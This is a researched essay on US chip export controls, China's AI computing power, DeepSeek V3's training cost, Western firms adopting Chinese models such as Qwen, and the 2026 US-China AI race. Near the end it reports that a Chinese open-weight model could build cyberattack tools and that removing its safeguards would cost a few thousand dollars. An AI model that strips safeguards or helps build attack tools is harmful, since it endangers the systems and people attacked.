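Stockpiling was a shorter-term answer. Chinese companies and local governments had bought up A100s before the ban, but Nvidia's next chip, the H100, was already about three times as powerful. Buyers could stock up again later because each rule still allowed some chips to be sold. For example, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when that chip was restricted.

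Chen was cautious about Chinese-made chips. Huawei's Ascend 910 was comparable to the V100, the predecessor of the A100, and Huawei relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had to obey the US rules. Analysts thought China might need a decade to build a factory as good as TSMC's were then. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has since become a partial alternative, and CSIS treats the partnership of Huawei and SMIC as the main potential rival to Nvidia and TSMC. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them, as in its CloudMatrix 384 system. *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that Beijing banned American AI chips to promote domestic ones. Such a ban also reduces dependence on CUDA, since customers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to rewrite their code, however much work that takes.

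The remaining idea was "decentralised training", which reduces communication so that distant chips with slow connections can work on one model. It would have been most useful under the 2022 rule, which allowed exports of powerful chips if their connections were slow. Since 2023, a chip's computing power alone has been enough to restrict its export. DeepSeek reduced communication between its H800s, but within a single cluster. The November 2026 rule also adds together the computing power of data centres that operate as a unit, so dividing a job among them wouldn't avoid the limit.

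Chen's list did not include smuggling, which CSIS considers one of the two main threats to the controls. The magazine has since covered smuggling at length, including in Chen's April 2026 cover story on the Super Micro case.

### How much computing power China has

A total for China would have to include chips bought legally, smuggled chips, rented capacity and domestic production. Nvidia's accounts cover only the legal purchases, and they list sales in dollars, not the number of chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips. By Chen's comparison of the H100 with the A100, that is equivalent to at least 240,000 A100s. The number would be lower if the sales included much other equipment, and it leaves out the chips China already had.

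Huawei's output is harder to estimate, and the people who discuss it often have a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia and wanted permission to sell to China, said the country was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* presents McGuire's rebuttal, and his *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the original controls.

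James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. McGuire could still be right about the shortage, because a domestic supplier can lead a market that two governments have largely closed to its strongest competitor, even if it can't supply all the chips its customers want.

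## DeepSeek and the gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models stayed close to American ones despite the shortage of chips. In December 2024, several weeks before DeepSeek released R1, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* reported that experts considered the leading Chinese models "on a par with their U.S. rivals", and that some people thought Chinese companies could overtake the American leaders. According to Semafor's *China is catching up to US tech rivals* (2024), The Wire China attributed this progress to a large stockpile of chips, talented engineers, brutal competition at home and cheap energy. Semafor also cited *The Wall Street Journal*, which expected the gap to widen because of the limits on high-end chips.

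Two months later the magazine's "Who's Who" opened with "the DeepSeek shock". The Wire China described DeepSeek's model as level with its Western peers, but produced at a fraction of the cost and with "far less powerful chips". The magazine had already reported the parity in December, but the claims about cost and chips were new. DeepSeek's own figures only partly support them.

### What V3 cost

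DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, made the news, but the famous $5.6 million figure is for V3, a general-purpose model released the month before. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of training by adding up the hours DeepSeek's H800 chips ran at each stage and multiplying the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

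| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which shapes how the model responds | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the whole job would take about 57 days. The number of chip-hours is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million from the model's size and the amount of training text. Anyone who downloads V3 can check its size but has to trust DeepSeek about the amount of text.

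DeepSeek acknowledged that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also omits salaries and failed runs, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. Buying 2,048 chips at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each would cost $51 million to $61 million. The $5.6 million is roughly what someone who already knew how to do the final run would pay to repeat it on rented chips, not what DeepSeek spent to develop V3.

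V3 was nonetheless cheap by the same measure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is $61.7 million, or 11 times V3's cost. OpenAI has not published chip-hours for its comparable models, so nobody outside the company can calculate their cost the same way.

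The phrase "far less powerful chips" is harder to defend, because the H800 calculates about as fast as the H100. Its main limitation, like the A800's, is a slower interconnect.

The claim of parity holds up, although DeepSeek matched OpenAI's scores several months later. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, wrote that R1 was the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, put V3 level with GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months before V3 came out, and a preview of o1 four months before R1.

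### How Americans reacted

Investors reacted most strongly. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 18 percent and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok. By that day, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS. Selling Nvidia made sense if developers were going to need fewer chips, but cheaper models can also lead people to use AI more. That November, Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) described very high earnings growth at Nvidia because of strong AI chip sales.

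Policy specialists disagreed about what DeepSeek's success meant for export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by making its engineers use computing power more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. Ball thought R1 did not invalidate the controls.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the developer some of the benefit of another company's research for the price of the queries. V3's chip-hours don't show whether DeepSeek did this, because post-training, where such answers would be especially useful, took only 0.2 percent of the hours, and the published total excludes the cost of obtaining data.

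Other companies have since faced the same accusation. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Beijing calls such accusations baseless, according to DW. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that the success of Moonshot's Kimi owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. She and the investigators could both be right, since a company can copy answers without owing most of its progress to them. The House report also attributes "much" of China's apparent progress to extraction, but establishing that would require knowing how good the models would have been without it.

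### Lin and Heim's case for smarter controls

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim responded in The Wire China on February 5, 2025, with an opinion piece that RAND republished as *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). The magazine's newsletter advertised it as explaining "why you shouldn't be fooled by China's recent AI advances". Lin and Heim were less dismissive, conceding that America's advantage in algorithms had weakened.

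Lin and Heim argue that efficiency gains are normal in AI. Over twelve years, they write, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 262,000-fold reduction overall, so a cheap model as good as GPT-4 was to be expected. However, V3 seems to have beaten this trend. It came out five months after Llama 3.1, a gap for which the trend would predict a reduction of about 35 percent, but it needed 91 percent fewer chip-hours. Llama may have been inefficient for its time, so one comparison doesn't refute the trend, but it suggests that DeepSeek's engineers achieved more than a routine improvement.

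They also argue that efficiency doesn't make chips less valuable. If a new method lets every chip do twice the work, a company with 100,000 chips still has ten times the capacity of one with 10,000. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

Lin and Heim also argue that computing power matters well beyond the final training run. Developers need it for experiments, most of which they discard. Reasoning models need more of it to answer questions, and their answers can become training data for later models. Evidence from Chinese companies supports this point especially well. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had said that the problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, later estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts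 Compute Gap With US* quotes him as saying that in China "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Egypt Independent reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders at below 20 percent and called even 20 percent very optimistic.

DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and it trained V3 on H800s, which the original rules allowed. Lin and Heim say that effective rules would have left it with the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing power than the H100. On that ratio, V3's 57-day training run would have taken more than a year on the same number of chips, or DeepSeek would have needed almost 14,000 chips to finish on time. The real penalty might have been smaller, because the H20 has a fast interconnect and high memory bandwidth. The calculation supports their claim that V3 would have been harder to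 train, but it doesn't suggest that training it would have been impossible.

They also blame weak oversight of TSMC, which had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) later estimated that these dies gave China the computing power of about a million H100s, far more than smuggling did, even by high estimates.

Lin and Heim conclude that the U.S. government should restrict the H20, update its rules faster and hire more technical staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The government restricted the H20 two months later but reversed that decision in the summer.

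Brookings raised the best objection, that scarcity makes Chinese companies better. Lin and Heim reply that if it did, start-ups with few chips would lead the industry, but the leaders are companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. Their answer is good on training methods but weaker on the chips themselves, because the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* credits the controls with promoting Chinese self-reliance.

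Lin and Heim thought in early 2025 that Huawei was uncompetitive and falling further behind. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, DeepSeek has since designed its V4 model to run on chips from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon. Accounts differ on how it trained V4, though several sources suggest it used both Nvidia and Huawei chips. V4 therefore supports the objection, but it does not show that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia.

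Lin and Heim's argument is also hard to disprove, because if every Chinese success is explained by a gap in the controls, no success can count as evidence against the controls. A fair test would be a leading model that a Chinese company had trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

### American companies start using Qwen

*Cheap and Open Source, Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, Rachel Cheung's November 2025 report for The Wire China, is about how a company choosing a model may care less about whether it is the best than about whether it is good enough for the price. Her main example is Airbnb, whose chief executive, Brian Chesky, had revealed that the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap".

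Lowy Institute's later report *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* notes that Airbnb used 13 models, including Qwen. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb told Congress that it runs customised versions of Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. The company said it had not paid a Chinese developer, so Alibaba can gain an important user without being paid.

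Cheung also reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had moved his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2, and that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, offered a tool for customising open models that included eight versions of Qwen. Users of a new coding tool from Cursor suspected that it was built on a Chinese model, partly because it tended to switch to Chinese characters. Cursor did not respond to Cheung. A year later the House investigation named Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as a user of Chinese models, which makes the suspicion more credible but does not prove that this tool used one.

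Price was a large part of the appeal. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, estimated that Chinese models typically cost users about one-fifth as much as foreign ones. MiniMax advertised its M2 at 8 percent of the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pointed to comparable scores on several tests. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told Cheung that prices were low partly because Chinese customers wouldn't pay what OpenAI charged.

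The available figures make it hard to tell how much people use these models. Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models based on Qwen, and Firstpost's *China’s low-cost open-source AI sweeps Silicon Valley, outweighing US’s security concerns* (2025) cites a Bloomberg figure of about 385.3 million Qwen downloads. But one download may serve a student's experiment or a chatbot with millions of customers. Chinese models had also entered the top ten on OpenRouter, a service that directs developers to different models, where American ones had dominated a year earlier. This ranking is closer to a measure of use, but it covers only developers who go through OpenRouter. A survey by the testing company Artificial Analysis found up to 82 percent of users open to Chinese models if the models ran outside China, but that figure doesn't measure how many used them.

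Cheung quotes a warning from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, that the use of Chinese models was "cutting into U.S. developers' historic global lead", and also cites the center's concerns about security. The department administers the export controls, so the center isn't a neutral observer of the competition, although that is no reason to dismiss its technical tests.

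### The 2026 scorecard

By March 2026 Cheung thought comparing the best models was no longer enough. Companies were building AI into their daily work, so they also cared about price, speed and reliability. The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* therefore compared the two countries on energy, data centres, chips and applications as well as models. The magazine's newsletter, *The Sino-U.S. AI Race* (2026), compared them on six factors and put the United States ahead on at least four.

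China's clearest lead was in electricity. Each year it adds generating capacity equal to twice Germany's total. On The Wire China's podcast, Cheung warned that this may help AI companies less than one would expect. Fixed contracts determine who can use much of the power, and a scholar who had visited data centres advertised as green told her that they still relied on coal.

The United States led in data centres, chips and revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had quarterly cloud revenues of more than $86 billion, against less than $8 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Cloud revenue is only a rough measure of income from AI because it includes a lot of ordinary computing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

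Cheung called the scorecard a snapshot based on imperfect measures and pointed out that people disagree about what winning would mean. The categories also overlap. A data centre without chips is, as she put it, an empty building, so the scorecard counts the American advantage in chips twice. A simple count gives electricity the same weight as chips, although Chinese executives were complaining publicly about a shortage of computing power, and Zhipu and ByteDance were struggling to keep their services stable.

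### How far behind?

The best American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Futurism's article on Stanford University's 2026 AI report. The lead had stayed in single digits over the previous year, and R1 had briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. The scores come from Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena's ratings work like those in chess. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. Many everyday questions don't require the best model, however, so the lead could be larger on long, difficult tasks.

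The gap looks different when it is estimated in months. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the Washington Examiner, in *The US-China AI war heats up*, that people used to put China about seven months behind. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the House report on November 20, 2026. It argues that even a six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

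Its main example is a model from Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than the six months that the chairmen reject. Such comparisons also miss anything American companies have since developed but not released.

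The more important difference is who can use the capability. Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview, but Zhipu published its model's weights, and the House report estimates that removing the safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A model with published weights can therefore give many more people a dangerous ability, even if it is months behind the best one.

Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to create an American open-weight initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A cheaper American model would address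 the reason companies gave for choosing Qwen. A ban would be hard to enforce, because a company that has downloaded a model can modify it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.
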